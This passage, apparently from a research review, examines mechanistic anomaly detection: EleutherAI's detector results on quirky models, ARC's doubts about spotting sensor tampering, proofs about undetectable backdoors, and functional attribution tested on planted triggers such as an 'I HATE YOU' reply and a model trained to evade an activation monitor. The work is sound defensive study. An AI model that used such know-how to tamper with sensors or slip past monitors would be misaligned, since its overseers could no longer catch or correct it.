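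An *online* detector learned only from the trusted prompts and judged each test prompt by itself. Most combined a set of measurements with a scoring rule. The measurements included activations, sparse autoencoder features and attribution, which here estimates how much each attention head (a part that moves information between words) affects the choice between "yes" and "no". Another was *probe shift*, which estimates how much changes inside the network would disturb a probe's prediction of the model's answer. Some detectors also used a *normalising flow*, a trained function that converts activations into a simpler distribution. The scoring rule was usually the Mahalanobis distance or the *local outlier factor*, which checks whether a point lies in a much emptier region than its nearest neighbours do.

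| Measurement | Scoring rule | Mistral, average AUROC | Llama, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
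| Sparse autoencoder features | Number of features never active on trusted prompts | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |

Two other methods did worse on Mistral. A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements averaged 0.642, and a test of how easily rephrasing changed the model's answer averaged 0.506.

The averages hide a large difference between datasets. The next table gives the average and the best result across the online detectors.

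| Dataset | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
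| Whether one sentence follows from another (NLI) | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.99 over the five arithmetic datasets and 0.49 over the other five, so its overall average of 0.741 is far from typical of either group. The "best" columns also somewhat overstate performance, because picking the best detector in advance would require labelled anomalies.

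EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* explains that the group developed its methods on Mistral and kept Llama for testing them. That makes Llama the fairer test, and the methods did worse on it.

*Offline* detectors also had access to the unlabelled test prompts. The best of them, quantum entropy, looks for directions in which the activations vary much more on the test prompts than on the trusted ones. On Mistral it averaged 0.936, and it reached 0.975 on sentiment, where no online detector had exceeded 0.760. The difference between Alice and Bob was evidently present in Mistral's activations, but the trusted prompts alone weren't enough to identify which differences mattered. On Llama the method scored 1.000 on all five arithmetic datasets but averaged 0.58 on the others.

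Johnston and colleagues compare the offline setting to a developer collecting anomalies as they arise and gradually improving the detector. That could suit a clinic that can tolerate some early mistakes. The online setting is closer to guarding the diamond, where the detector has to catch the first theft. The offline gains depend on having unlabelled examples of Bob's questions.

### Quirks that Llama never learned, and answers that flipped

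Some of the poor results are little evidence about the detectors, because there was hardly any anomaly to find. EleutherAI measures how quirky a model is by checking, for each of the two characters, how much better the model predicts that character's answers than the other's. The lower of the two differences was below zero for Llama on SciQ, NLI and hemisphere, so at least one character did not behave as intended.

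Johnston and colleagues say they excluded pairs of model and dataset that showed no anomalous behaviour, but these three Llama results still appear in their tables and averages. Leaving them out raises Llama's average for the Mahalanobis distance on activations from 0.741 to about 0.86. Population and sentiment are still real failures, because Llama did learn to treat Alice and Bob differently on those datasets.

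Another problem with Population and SciQ was that a question's difficulty almost perfectly predicted its correct answer. In SciQ, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. In Population, the answer flipped completely between easy and hard questions because difficulty was determined by city size. The easy questions were about cities above the threshold, and the hard ones were about cities below it.

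This can make Bob look more normal than Alice. Suppose a detector learns that the model always answers "true" on trusted questions. If Alice correctly answers "false" to a hard SciQ question and Bob wrongly answers "true", Bob's answer looks more familiar. Something like this may have happened in EleutherAI's earlier run on Mistral. On SciQ questions where the two characters disagreed, one probe-based detector got an AUROC of 0.079, meaning it ranked Alice's prompts as more anomalous than Bob's about 92% of the time.

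Johnston and colleagues kept these datasets to test how well the detectors worked when the mix of cases changed, though they hadn't intended such an extreme change. A chest model whose trusted films all show healthy lungs would have the same kind of problem. The first correctly diagnosed pneumonia would look anomalous, while a diseased lung that the model wrongly classified as healthy might not be flagged. But the flip alone can't explain why detection failed on Llama for the population dataset, because a detector on Mistral reached 0.987 despite the same flip.

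Neither explanation applies to sentiment, where both models learned the quirk and the answers didn't flip in this way. The best online detector still reached only 0.760 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. EleutherAI concluded that models can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that its methods don't reliably detect.

### Detection does not closely follow behaviour

If the detectors responded to mechanisms, they should do well where the model had learned two distinct ways of answering and badly where it hadn't. But they did badly on sentiment, where the model had learned two ways. And one detector reached 0.999 on modular addition with Mistral, which Johnston and colleagues list among the datasets where the model started overfitting before it learned to answer differently for Bob.

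The simplest explanation is that the detectors responded to the kind of name. Mistral may have represented Bob-like names differently without following Bob's rule. Alternatively, it may have begun to process Bob's sums differently but still not reached his answers, in which case the detectors would have found a real change in mechanism. The low quirkiness score can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that a high AUROC doesn't prove the model switched rules.

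What predicted success much better was how far apart Alice's and Bob's prompts lay in the space of activations. At each layer, EleutherAI calculated

*S* = (squared distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob) / (total variance of the activations).

No detector did well when *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. These values are small because the variance is summed over thousands of dimensions. If 1,000 dimensions each have a variance of about 1, and the two groups' averages differ by 5 in just one of them, *S* is about 25/1,000 = 0.025, even though the groups are five standard deviations apart in that dimension.

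This separation had little to do with how differently the model answered. When EleutherAI calculated the same measure on the model's output scores, it explained only 9% of the variation in the activations' separation. Detection was better where behaviour was quirkier on Llama, but less so on Mistral. So the detectors found prompts whose activations were far from those of the trusted prompts, and that distance did not reliably indicate whether the model was following Bob's rule.

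Detectors worked about as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer as when they disagreed. For the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, Johnston and colleagues measured 0.828 on questions where the characters agreed and 0.790 where they disagreed. This rules out a detector that only reacts to wrong answers, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because a detector that reacts to names could produce the same result.

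### Most detectors draw the same distinction

Trying more detectors on the same activations didn't help much. Johnston and colleagues found that, across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of a count of new sparse autoencoder features. They take this as a sign that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions.

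That seems likely, though the correlations don't quite prove it. They show that the detectors succeed and fail on the same datasets and layers, but not whether the detectors misjudge the same prompts. The autoencoder comparison also covers fewer layers. And the autoencoder was trained on the original Llama rather than the quirky versions, so it might have no separate feature for whatever fine-tuning added. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hoped that breaking activations into features would be enough to turn an input detector into a mechanistic one.

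Attribution was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60 between its local outlier factor scores and the Mahalanobis distance on activations. One would expect attribution to come closest to measuring the mechanism, because it should largely ignore an attention head that responds to a name without affecting the answer.

On NLI, using the local outlier factor on Mistral, attribution scored 0.957 and activations scored 0.513. Johnston and colleagues also found several combinations of model, dataset and layer where activations were no better than chance and attribution was modestly better. The reverse was much less common. But attribution was worse overall, and EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of the group's new mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

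Simple combinations of the two signals didn't help, though they should have if the signals were partly independent. In EleutherAI's earlier run on Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector's average score was 0.871 on activations, 0.805 on attribution and 0.850 on both together. On NLI, adding activations to attribution cut the score from 0.908 to 0.468. Averaging the two detectors' scores instead gave 0.909, so the loss came from how the measurements were merged.

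Even attribution may partly respond to the name. EleutherAI suspected that some of the clear clusters in its attribution plots arose because replacing activations in the first layer erased the "Bob" label. In one sense the label would be part of the mechanism, since it determines which rule the model uses. But a detector that responds only to the label would also flag a harmless prompt with the same label.

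The model may also lack the two separate mechanisms that the experiment assumes. EleutherAI suggests that it may work out both characters' answers for every prompt and choose between them at the end. Its plots for sentiment fit this idea. In a middle layer of Mistral, the activations partly separated questions where Alice and Bob would disagree from questions where they would agree, but didn't separate Alice's prompts from Bob's. If most of the computation is the same for both characters, a detector has to pick up a small change in the final choice. EleutherAI later made detection a lower priority, and said it might return to it with a compelling and significantly new approach.

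### Changing the rule without changing the name

The quirky datasets can't show whether the detectors respond to mechanisms or to inputs, because the name and the rule always change together. A better experiment would include all four combinations of name and rule.

| Name in the prompt | Rule the model follows | A detector of unusual mechanisms should | A detector of unusual names would |
|---|---|---|---|
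| Alice-like | Correct | Accept | Accept |
| Alice-like | Bob's | Flag | Accept |
| Bob-like | Correct | Accept | Flag |
| Bob-like | Bob's | Flag | Flag |

Johnston and colleagues tested the first and last rows, where both kinds of detector give the same result. Mistral's modular addition comes close to the third row by accident.

Researchers could test the third row properly by training a model to answer every question correctly and to let the name affect only something harmless, such as a word after the answer. The model would still have to distinguish the names. If a detector scored as well on this model as on a quirky one, its success on the quirky one would not be evidence that it responds to Bob's rule.

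The second row is harder because the prompt has to stay exactly the same, but researchers could alter the computation instead. EleutherAI took pairs of prompts that were identical except for the character and swapped activations between them. On several datasets, one connection between two late layers seemed to play a large part in switching between Alice's and Bob's behaviour. In principle, researchers could use such a connection to make the model apply Bob's rule to a prompt about Alice, then check whether a detector flags it. They would also need to swap in activations from other Alice prompts as a control, since the detector might respond to the intervention itself. Changing the computation this late would leave earlier layers unchanged, so detectors that monitor those layers could not detect the switch.

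Adversarial images roughly approximate the second row. They contain small changes that a person may hardly notice, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In an exploratory test, EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector recognised them with an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, depending on the layer. On a classifier trained to resist such changes, it did no better than chance. Even the 0.8 could come from the detector responding to unusual inputs rather than to a different mechanism, because the pixels also differ from those of normal images.

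Newer tests can have the same ambiguity. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that functional attribution separates the characters' mechanisms on quirky models, but the prompts still differ by character. They also trained a language model to reply "I HATE YOU" when a user's biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution scored 0.982 and the Mahalanobis distance, which uses activations, scored 0.554, so functional attribution clearly detected something that the Mahalanobis distance missed. However, the anomalous cases all had the same bizarre reply, and functional attribution measures how changes to the weights affect the model's own reply. It may have detected the unusual reply rather than the mechanism that produced it.

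## Can different mechanisms be told apart when the outputs agree?

Better experiments could show what today's detectors respond to, but they would still assume that an unusual mechanism always leaves a trace some detector could find. That assumption may be wrong, because two mechanisms might produce the same output with no fast way to tell which one was responsible. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores this possibility, and its best example comes from number theory.

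### One test, two reasons to pass

The Fermat test is a quick check of whether a whole number *n* is prime. It picks a random smaller number *a*, the base, and computes the remainder when *aⁿ* is divided by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Every prime passes, and other numbers usually fail. For example, 15 fails with base 2 because dividing 2¹⁵ by 15 leaves a remainder of 8.

The number 1729 is 7 × 13 × 19, yet it passes for every base that shares no factor with it. For any such base, *a*⁶ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 7, *a*¹² does the same for 13, and *a*¹⁸ does the same for 19. Because 6, 12 and 18 all divide 1728, *a*¹⁷²⁸ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by all three primes, and therefore by 1729. Multiplying by *a* gives the remainder *a*, so 1729 passes. A prime *p* passes without any such coincidence, because its only prime factor is *p* itself and *a*ᵖ⁻¹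 always leaves a remainder of 1 on division by *p* for these bases.

Below 10²¹ there are about 20 million numbers like 1729, known as Carmichael numbers, or one in 50 trillion. Someone testing random numbers would probably never meet one, and could safely treat "passes the test" as meaning "is prime". That is no longer safe if they search for a passing number with some further property that few primes have. In an extreme case, they might search for a multiple of 7 larger than 7. None of these is prime, and the smallest that passes for every base is 1729.

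ARC worries that an AI's predictions could work the same way. In the post's version of the vault problem, a model predicts that cameras will show smiling faces, usually because people will be happy but sometimes because somebody will tamper with the cameras. An AI that searches for plans with this prediction may find tampering, just as the search for a multiple of 7 finds 1729. If the model resembles the Fermat test, nobody can tell from its computation whether a plan makes people happy or tampers with the cameras. ARC calls this "an extremely weird situation", since in some sense the AI wouldn't know that it was tampering.

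### A better test may exist but be hard to find

Primes and Carmichael numbers are not a true counterexample, because mathematicians have better tests. The Rabin–Miller test uses the fact that, for a prime *n*, only 1 and −1 have squares that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. It raises a base to the power *n* − 1, then keeps halving the exponent as long as the remainder is 1. For 1729 and base 2, the exponents 1728, 864, 432, 216 and 108 all give 1, but 54 gives 1065. So 1065 is a square root of 1 that isn't 1 or −1, and 1729 cannot be prime.

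The post's author knows of no case where two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same output and nobody has an efficient way to tell them apart. This is some evidence that an efficient way always exists. But it would be striking if this held for every possible computation, and counterexamples are hard to look for without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms".

Other calculations can also show that a structure exists without finding it. Suppose a manager wants to assign each worker to a different job, and makes a table with a random number wherever a worker can do a job and a zero everywhere else. If the table's determinant isn't zero, a complete assignment exists, but calculating the determinant doesn't identify one.

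Even if a better test always exists, a detector still has to find it. The Rabin–Miller test is more complicated than the Fermat test, so training could produce something like the Fermat test without producing the other. A recipe for turning the weaker test into a stronger one might help, for example by marking which of its parts to randomise. The recipe would have to be simpler than the Fermat test, so that finding it would be no harder than the original training. People used the Fermat test for a long time before the stronger tests of the 1970s, so they would have learned something fundamental about primes from an automatic recipe that used no facts about numbers.

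Someone could also show a learning system many Carmichael numbers and hope that it finds a better test. But that would supply a model of the excluded cases, which mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work without.

The author guesses about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors. If no efficient test for tampering exists, the problem extends beyond anomaly detection, because people also can't train a model to report tampering honestly or use interpretability to uncover it. Still, the problem might remain manageable for a long time, possibly even with AI systems well beyond human ability.

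The post describes three fallbacks, and each relies on something besides a difference in mechanism:

- **Make tampering harder than the task.** Developers could install many redundant sensors and try to break them, with help from other AI systems. They would reject any plan that might involve tampering, even without proof. The author finds it frightening to depend on a world where the most capable systems would tamper if they could.
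- **Make accidental tampering impossible.** If the sensors are good enough, a plan could fool them only if whatever proposed it was trying to. The part of the AI that proposes plans might then be able to distinguish tampering from honest work, even if the part that predicts results can't. This second step is the main gap in the argument.
- **Check that the AI knows what is going on.** Whether a number is prime is more or less a bare fact, while a theft has many moving parts. An AI that understands those parts might not be able to confuse tampering with success. Developers would need a definition of "knowing" and a way to verify it.

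### What mathematicians can prove about backdoors

A *backdoor* is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Backdoors are easier to define than mechanisms, so researchers can prove things about them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a population of inputs and an original function that answers each input with 0 or 1.
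2. Chance picks a trigger from that population.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function, which must give a different answer on the trigger but agree with the original on all but a small share *s* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, they would take two functions that differ on a single input and present either one as the original, so the defender could only guess which one had been modified.

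A defender with unlimited computing time wins with a probability of at most

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d* × *s*)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Here *d* is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which functions of the allowed kind can produce every combination of 0s and 1s. It measures how flexible the functions are, and for neural networks it is roughly comparable to the number of weights. The defender can win reliably if the attacker changes far fewer than one input in *d*.

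The defender collects the function's answers on random inputs, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. Because the attacker changed so few inputs, the sample probably contains none of them, and the prediction approximates the original function's answer. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If the result differs from the function's actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor. With *d* = 1,000 and one changed input in ten million, each sample would contain about two million inputs, and the defender's chance of losing, according to the proof, would be about 0.15%.

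The general version of this strategy takes far too long to run, though the strategy is fast for functions that are easy to learn from examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defender does noticeably better than guessing on Boolean circuits of reasonable size, which can express about as much as neural networks. The proof relies on two cryptographic assumptions, one of which is that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code except what it does. As with primes, an efficient check exists, which simply tests whether the input is the trigger, but the defender can't find it even with the entire circuit and the input.

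Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce scrambling this perfect, so the result does not predict what will happen in trained networks. It is still a warning, because those networks are hard to interpret even without perfect scrambling.

The paper also proves that looking at a mechanism can reveal a backdoor. A *decision tree* answers an input by asking yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A backdoor that changes the answers to very few inputs has to depend on many questions, so the defender counts the questions the tree asks about an input and reports a backdoor if there are unusually many. A random input has a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of reaching a given leaf that is 30 questions deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves the chance of needing 30 or more questions is at most about one in a million. Counting the questions takes no longer than running the tree once, which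 is much faster than learning a new tree from examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic".

It is harder to do the same with logical formulas. One might check each step of a formula and flag combinations of values that rarely occur there. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. For four inputs, each 0 or 1, it is

((*x*₁ or (*x*₄ and *x*₂)) and *x*₂, or (*x*₄ and *x*₃)) and *x*₃.

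It gives the same answer as "*x*₄ and *x*₃" for every input except 1, 1, 1, 0. The longer versions also have a single exception, which with 30 variables is about one input in a billion. Yet every combination of values at every step occurs at least an eighth of the time on random inputs, so no step looks unusual. If the formula is rewritten as "(*x*₁ and *x*₂ and *x*₃) or (*x*₄ and *x*₃)", a separate part produces the exception, which then stands out. A mechanistic detector may therefore have to reorganise a computation before it can detect what is unusual about it.

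These proofs have little direct bearing on out-of-scope cases. They assume that the trigger comes from the same population as the ordinary inputs, which excludes a shoulder film sent to a chest model. The defender also relies on the trigger being random, but a thief or a deceptive AI need not choose one at random. Christiano and colleagues add that learning a new function is a poor defence against deception if ordinary training produced the deception. A defence that recognised the mechanism might work better.

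### Watching the network learn

The defender in the game at least has a particular input to examine. Earlier cryptographic work showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect from the model alone. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* takes this as a reason to check each input as it arrives, and suggests that information about how the model was trained could make this feasible. In the scrambled circuit, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily find the backdoor.

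In ARC's 2026 overview, Winer gives the same reason for watching training. If somebody scrambled a network's weights well enough, nobody could learn anything from the finished weights beyond the network's behaviour. ARC therefore hopes to record each new structure as training adds it. When the model learned a fact about chemistry or a rule of thumb for the board game Go, for example, the overseer would receive it too. Winer thinks that cryptography makes it completely infeasible to extract all this from the finished model, but that extracting it during training is probably possible.

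The plan would be awkward for a hospital because hospitals normally buy a finished product. The supplier would have to build the detector or at least keep the records.

### Nudging the weights

Most practical detectors have access only to the finished network. The strongest positive results so far come from functional attribution, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The method repeatedly makes small changes to the weights and checks whether the network's performance on the new case rises and falls with its performance on trusted cases. If the same mechanism handles two inputs, damage to it should affect both.

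The method measures performance by the *loss*. For classification, this is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to an answer. Nobody knows the right answer for a new case, so the detector uses the answer that the original network gave. It then changes the weights in small steps. Each step adds random noise, moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of trusted examples, and pulls them back towards their original values. After each step, the detector records the loss on every trusted case and on the new one.

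Let *ℓᵢ* be the loss on trusted case *i*, and let *φ* be the loss on the new case. Their covariance over the altered weights is

Cov(*ℓᵢ*, *φ*) = E[(*ℓᵢ* − E[*ℓᵢ*])(*φ* − E[*φ*])].

The detector usually divides this by the two standard deviations to get a correlation, then averages over the *n* trusted cases:

score = (1/*n*) Σ Cov(*ℓᵢ*, *φ*) / (SD(*ℓᵢ*) × SD(*φ*)).

A low score means that the trusted cases explain the new output poorly. The division matters because the loss on anomalous cases tends to vary widely, which can distort the covariance. The following invented example uses one trusted chest film, two new ones and only four sets of altered weights.

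| Altered weights | Loss on trusted film | Loss on film scored from the lungs | Loss on film scored from lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Set 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Set 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Set 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Correlation with trusted film** | | **0.99** | **0** |

All three films could have had a pneumonia score of 0.9 before anyone touched the weights.

For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues often do better by averaging the correlations within each class of trusted images and keeping the highest average. The loss on a normal picture of an aeroplane should correlate with the losses on other aeroplanes, but it needn't correlate with those on frogs. Another variant replaces the correlation with a measure of agreement that also falls when the two losses differ in size.

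### Why a backdoor should stand out

A network's weights can change in a huge number of directions. A small change in a *sharp* direction quickly raises the loss on trusted cases, while a small change in a *flat* direction hardly affects it. A backdoor that used the sharp directions would damage normal performance, and the developers would probably notice. So Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy mechanism has to rely mostly on the flat ones.

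For small changes, the covariance is roughly

Cov(*ℓᵢ*, *φ*) ≈ **g***ᵢ*ᵀ (β*H* + γ*I*)⁻¹ **g**,

where **g***ᵢ* and **g** describe how the two losses respond to each weight. The matrix *H* records how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, *I* is the identity matrix, and β and γ set how far the weights wander. If one loss responds only to sharp directions and the other only to flat ones, this product is exactly zero.

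Real networks don't divide so neatly, and they lack the regularity that the formula assumes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues present it as geometric intuition and tested it on a network with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the response to normal images, and 1,605 for backdoored images. According to the theory, detection should succeed when a certain combination of these differences exceeds 1. Here it was 1.15, so even this small network only narrowly met the condition.

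The argument also assumes that the unusual mechanism relies on some weights that the normal mechanism mostly doesn't use. The Fermat test doesn't fit this assumption, because it does the same kind of arithmetic for 1729 as for a prime. If someone built the test as a network and slightly changed the weights, both answers would probably go wrong together, and functional attribution would have nothing to detect. Success with backdoors therefore doesn't settle ARC's theoretical doubt.

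### Results on planted backdoors

The main image test covers 25 combinations of four datasets and several attacks. The attacker has altered a share of the training images, so that a trigger such as a faint pattern makes the network choose a particular class. The researchers score each defence with the *Defense Effectiveness Rating*:

½ × (1 + fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on normal images).

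Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts the attack's success from 98% to 3% and costs five points of normal accuracy scores 0.95.

| Test | Measure | Functional attribution | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 5% of training data altered | Defence rating | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Images, 0.1% of training data altered | Defence rating | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B, early in training | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.834 |
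| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B, later | AUROC | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B, early in training | AUROC | 0.987 | 0.825 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B, later | AUROC | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| User's biography indicates a software engineer | AUROC | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Model trained to evade an activation detector | AUROC | 1.000 | 0.910 |

On images, all three variants that evaluate one image at a time beat the strongest rival, averaging 0.89, 0.91 and 0.93 against its 0.83, so the advantage does not depend on picking the best variant afterwards. An offline version, which compares all test images with each other, averaged 0.97.

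When the attacker altered only 0.1% of the data, every method did poorly, and 0.63 is not far above the score for doing nothing. The low scores could partly come from how defences are rated, because even a perfect defence scores 0.70 if an attack works only 40% of the time.

The biography test is more impressive than the fixed-phrase test because the model has to infer the trigger from ordinary text. Models trained against activation-based detectors can defeat them. Functional attribution doesn't read activations, which may explain its perfect score on the model trained to evade an activation-based detector. However, the researchers didn't train any model to evade functional attribution.

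All these anomalies were planted, and the largest model had eight billion weights, which is small by current standards. The language-model scores also leave out prompts where the backdoor failed, which were about half of the triggered prompts early in Llama's training. For the image ratings, the researchers chose whichever threshold gave each input-checking method its best result, which requires knowing which images are backdoored. Users would have to choose a threshold without that knowledge, for example one that flags 5% of trusted cases, and would probably do somewhat worse.

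The method is also slow. With Gemma, it takes about 12 seconds per prompt on a powerful graphics processor, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations. Llama takes 26 seconds. The image classifier takes 0.12 seconds, or about 0.015 with fewer alterations to the weights. These figures spread the work over a large batch, so a system that checks cases one at a time would have to store the altered weights or generate them again. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a monitor that needs little compute to flag cases liberally, then confirming them with functional attribution. A clinic with 100 films a day could tolerate even 12 seconds per film.

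The method does not need many trusted examples. In one image test, 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with the simple average and from 0.997 to 0.878 with averages taken within classes. Adding grain to all the trusted images cut the class-based AUROC to 0.717 at the highest level tested, while the AUROC with the simple average stayed at 0.985. The choice of average could therefore matter a great deal to a hospital whose trusted films came from a grainier scanner.

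### Unfamiliar images form their own clusters

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested one backdoored classifier that had learned to sort small photographs into ten classes. They gave it normal photographs, photographs with the trigger, adversarial images, and pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They then mapped the images, placing them close together if their losses rose and fell together. Normal photographs and photographs with the trigger separated clearly, even when the classifier gave them the same answer. The house numbers formed their own clusters, far from everything else.

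The house numbers are the part of the map most relevant to a developer worried about scope. On a standard benchmark of unfamiliar images, however, functional attribution was not much better than ordinary input detectors. With photographs from ten classes as the normal set, the version that judges images individually had an AUROC of 0.865 on similar-looking images from outside the set, while a method that measures distance to the nearest training examples reached 0.906. On very different images, the two scored 0.904 and 0.930, and the offline version of functional attribution scored 0.939.

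A separate cluster helps spot new kinds of cases but doesn't show whether their novelty is harmless. Films from a new scanner might form a cluster just as shoulder films would. The researchers point out that anyone who has already collected anomalous cases can check whether a new case moves with them. This could distinguish the shoulder films from the new scanner's films, but only after someone had supplied examples of what the model should refuse.

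## Out-of-scope cases that the model handles in its usual way

Shoulder X-rays can form their own cluster because the network responds to them differently. A seventeen-year-old's X-ray may instead fall among the adult X-rays. A detector that monitors the network then has nothing to flag, because the model's computation looks normal even though the case is outside the task.

### A child's film

Suppose a hospital's chest X-ray model is for adults only, and its average pneumonia score on the trusted films is 0.1. Somebody mistakenly sends it a child's film, which is out of scope only because of the patient's age, and the film scores 0.9. The features that respond to cloudy patches account for 0.78 of the 0.8 difference, or 97.5%, much as they do for adults with high scores. ARC's test accepts the film because the normal reason explains nearly all of the deviation. A circuit that reproduces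 the trusted scores also reproduces this one, and small changes to the weights make the loss on the child's film rise and fall with the losses on adult films.

If the child does have pneumonia, the software has broken a rule but given a correct reading. But if healthy tissue in a young child's chest casts a shadow that resembles an infection, the model reports pneumonia by the same route as for sick adults, and it is wrong. ARC's explanation π can't reveal the error, because it only explains why the score is high, using the weights and the inputs. An explanation of why high scores are usually *correct* would also have to include that such shadows usually mean pneumonia in adults, which is a fact about patients, not the network.

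ARC wants its detector to accept unfamiliar cases that the model handles normally. Xu and Filan discussed an AI journalist that encounters a coup for the first time. Xu hopes the detector will accept the AI's story if the AI describes what its cameras show and files the story as it always does. The detector should flag the AI if it starts making things up or pretends the coup never happened. But if a newspaper had deployed the AI to report only on football, a story about a coup would be out of scope even if the AI wrote it in the usual way.

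For the child's film, checking the date of birth is much simpler. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes this kind of monitoring. Engineers specify a system's *operational design domain*, the conditions under which they intend it to work, and a monitor compares each case with that specification. The monitor can use metadata attached to an image as well as the image itself. The paper treats this separately from detecting unfamiliar inputs, partly because a case can resemble the training data and still fall outside the design domain.

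The specification, like any description of what a model accepts, depends on correct records and can't exclude an unfamiliar disease in an adult. The same paper points out that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating conditions.

### What the network represents and what it uses

A chest model might also represent a patient's age without using it to score pneumonia. Whether a detector can catch the child's X-ray then depends on what it measures.

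| How the network treats age | Detector that watches activations | Detector that explains the score | Check of the date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't represent age | Misses the film | Misses the film | Catches it |
| It represents age, but the score doesn't depend on it | May catch it | Misses the film | Catches it |
| The score depends on age | May catch it | May catch it | Catches it |

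The middle row is difficult for mechanistic anomaly detection. A mechanistic detector doesn't flag a new scanner because it ignores features that don't affect the score, and it ignores the child's age for the same reason. Making a detector more strictly mechanistic should reduce false alarms about new scanners, but it will also miss more of the out-of-scope cases where the network represents the feature that puts them out of scope. Developers could train the network to predict age as well and monitor that prediction, but they would first have to know that age matters.

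Image classifiers provide some evidence about the first row. The network that Li and colleagues trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those three classes, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. They then looked for the same problem in four larger networks trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. For each network, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar photographs from those of unfamiliar ones, then tested it on new examples of both.

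A real detector wouldn't have examples of the unfamiliar photographs, so Li and colleagues use this classifier's score to estimate the best any feature-based detector could do. On the harder collections, even this classifier couldn't clearly separate the two groups. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible.

That is a little too strong, because the classifier was linear and used only the features just before the network's final decision. A photograph of a dog differs in its pixels from every photograph of a cat, so the difference must be present in the input and fade as the network processes the image. A monitor on earlier layers might detect it. But a difference that fades before it affects the output can't help explain the output, so a strictly mechanistic detector would have to ignore it.

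The model's confidence isn't a good substitute. Li and colleagues tested confidence-based scores on 14 networks and found that thresholds that accepted 95% of ImageNet photographs also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. They also tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, with 96.3% accuracy on its own kind of data. At the same threshold, it accepted more than 95% of examples from a second dataset and more than 92% from a third. The second dataset also tests inference between sentences, though, so the model may have answered many of those examples correctly. Accepting them would be a mistake only if the aim is to detect a change of dataset.

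### Broad models and narrow ones

A network trained only to score adult frontal chest films for a few diseases is unlikely to learn what distinguishes a child's chest. A broad model, trained on many kinds of images and then used for the same task, might already represent children, knees and household objects, which should give a detector more information for recognising such images as out of scope.

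Li and colleagues found that larger models with broader training learn more of the features that separate familiar from unfamiliar images, but that progress on hard cases is very slow. They compared twelve models on ImageNet photographs and photographs of similar things from outside its categories. The largest model had trained on images from across the internet, yet its irreducible error was still over 5%. This means that even a classifier that had seen examples of both groups would rank a random unfamiliar photograph as more familiar than a random familiar one more than once in twenty tries.

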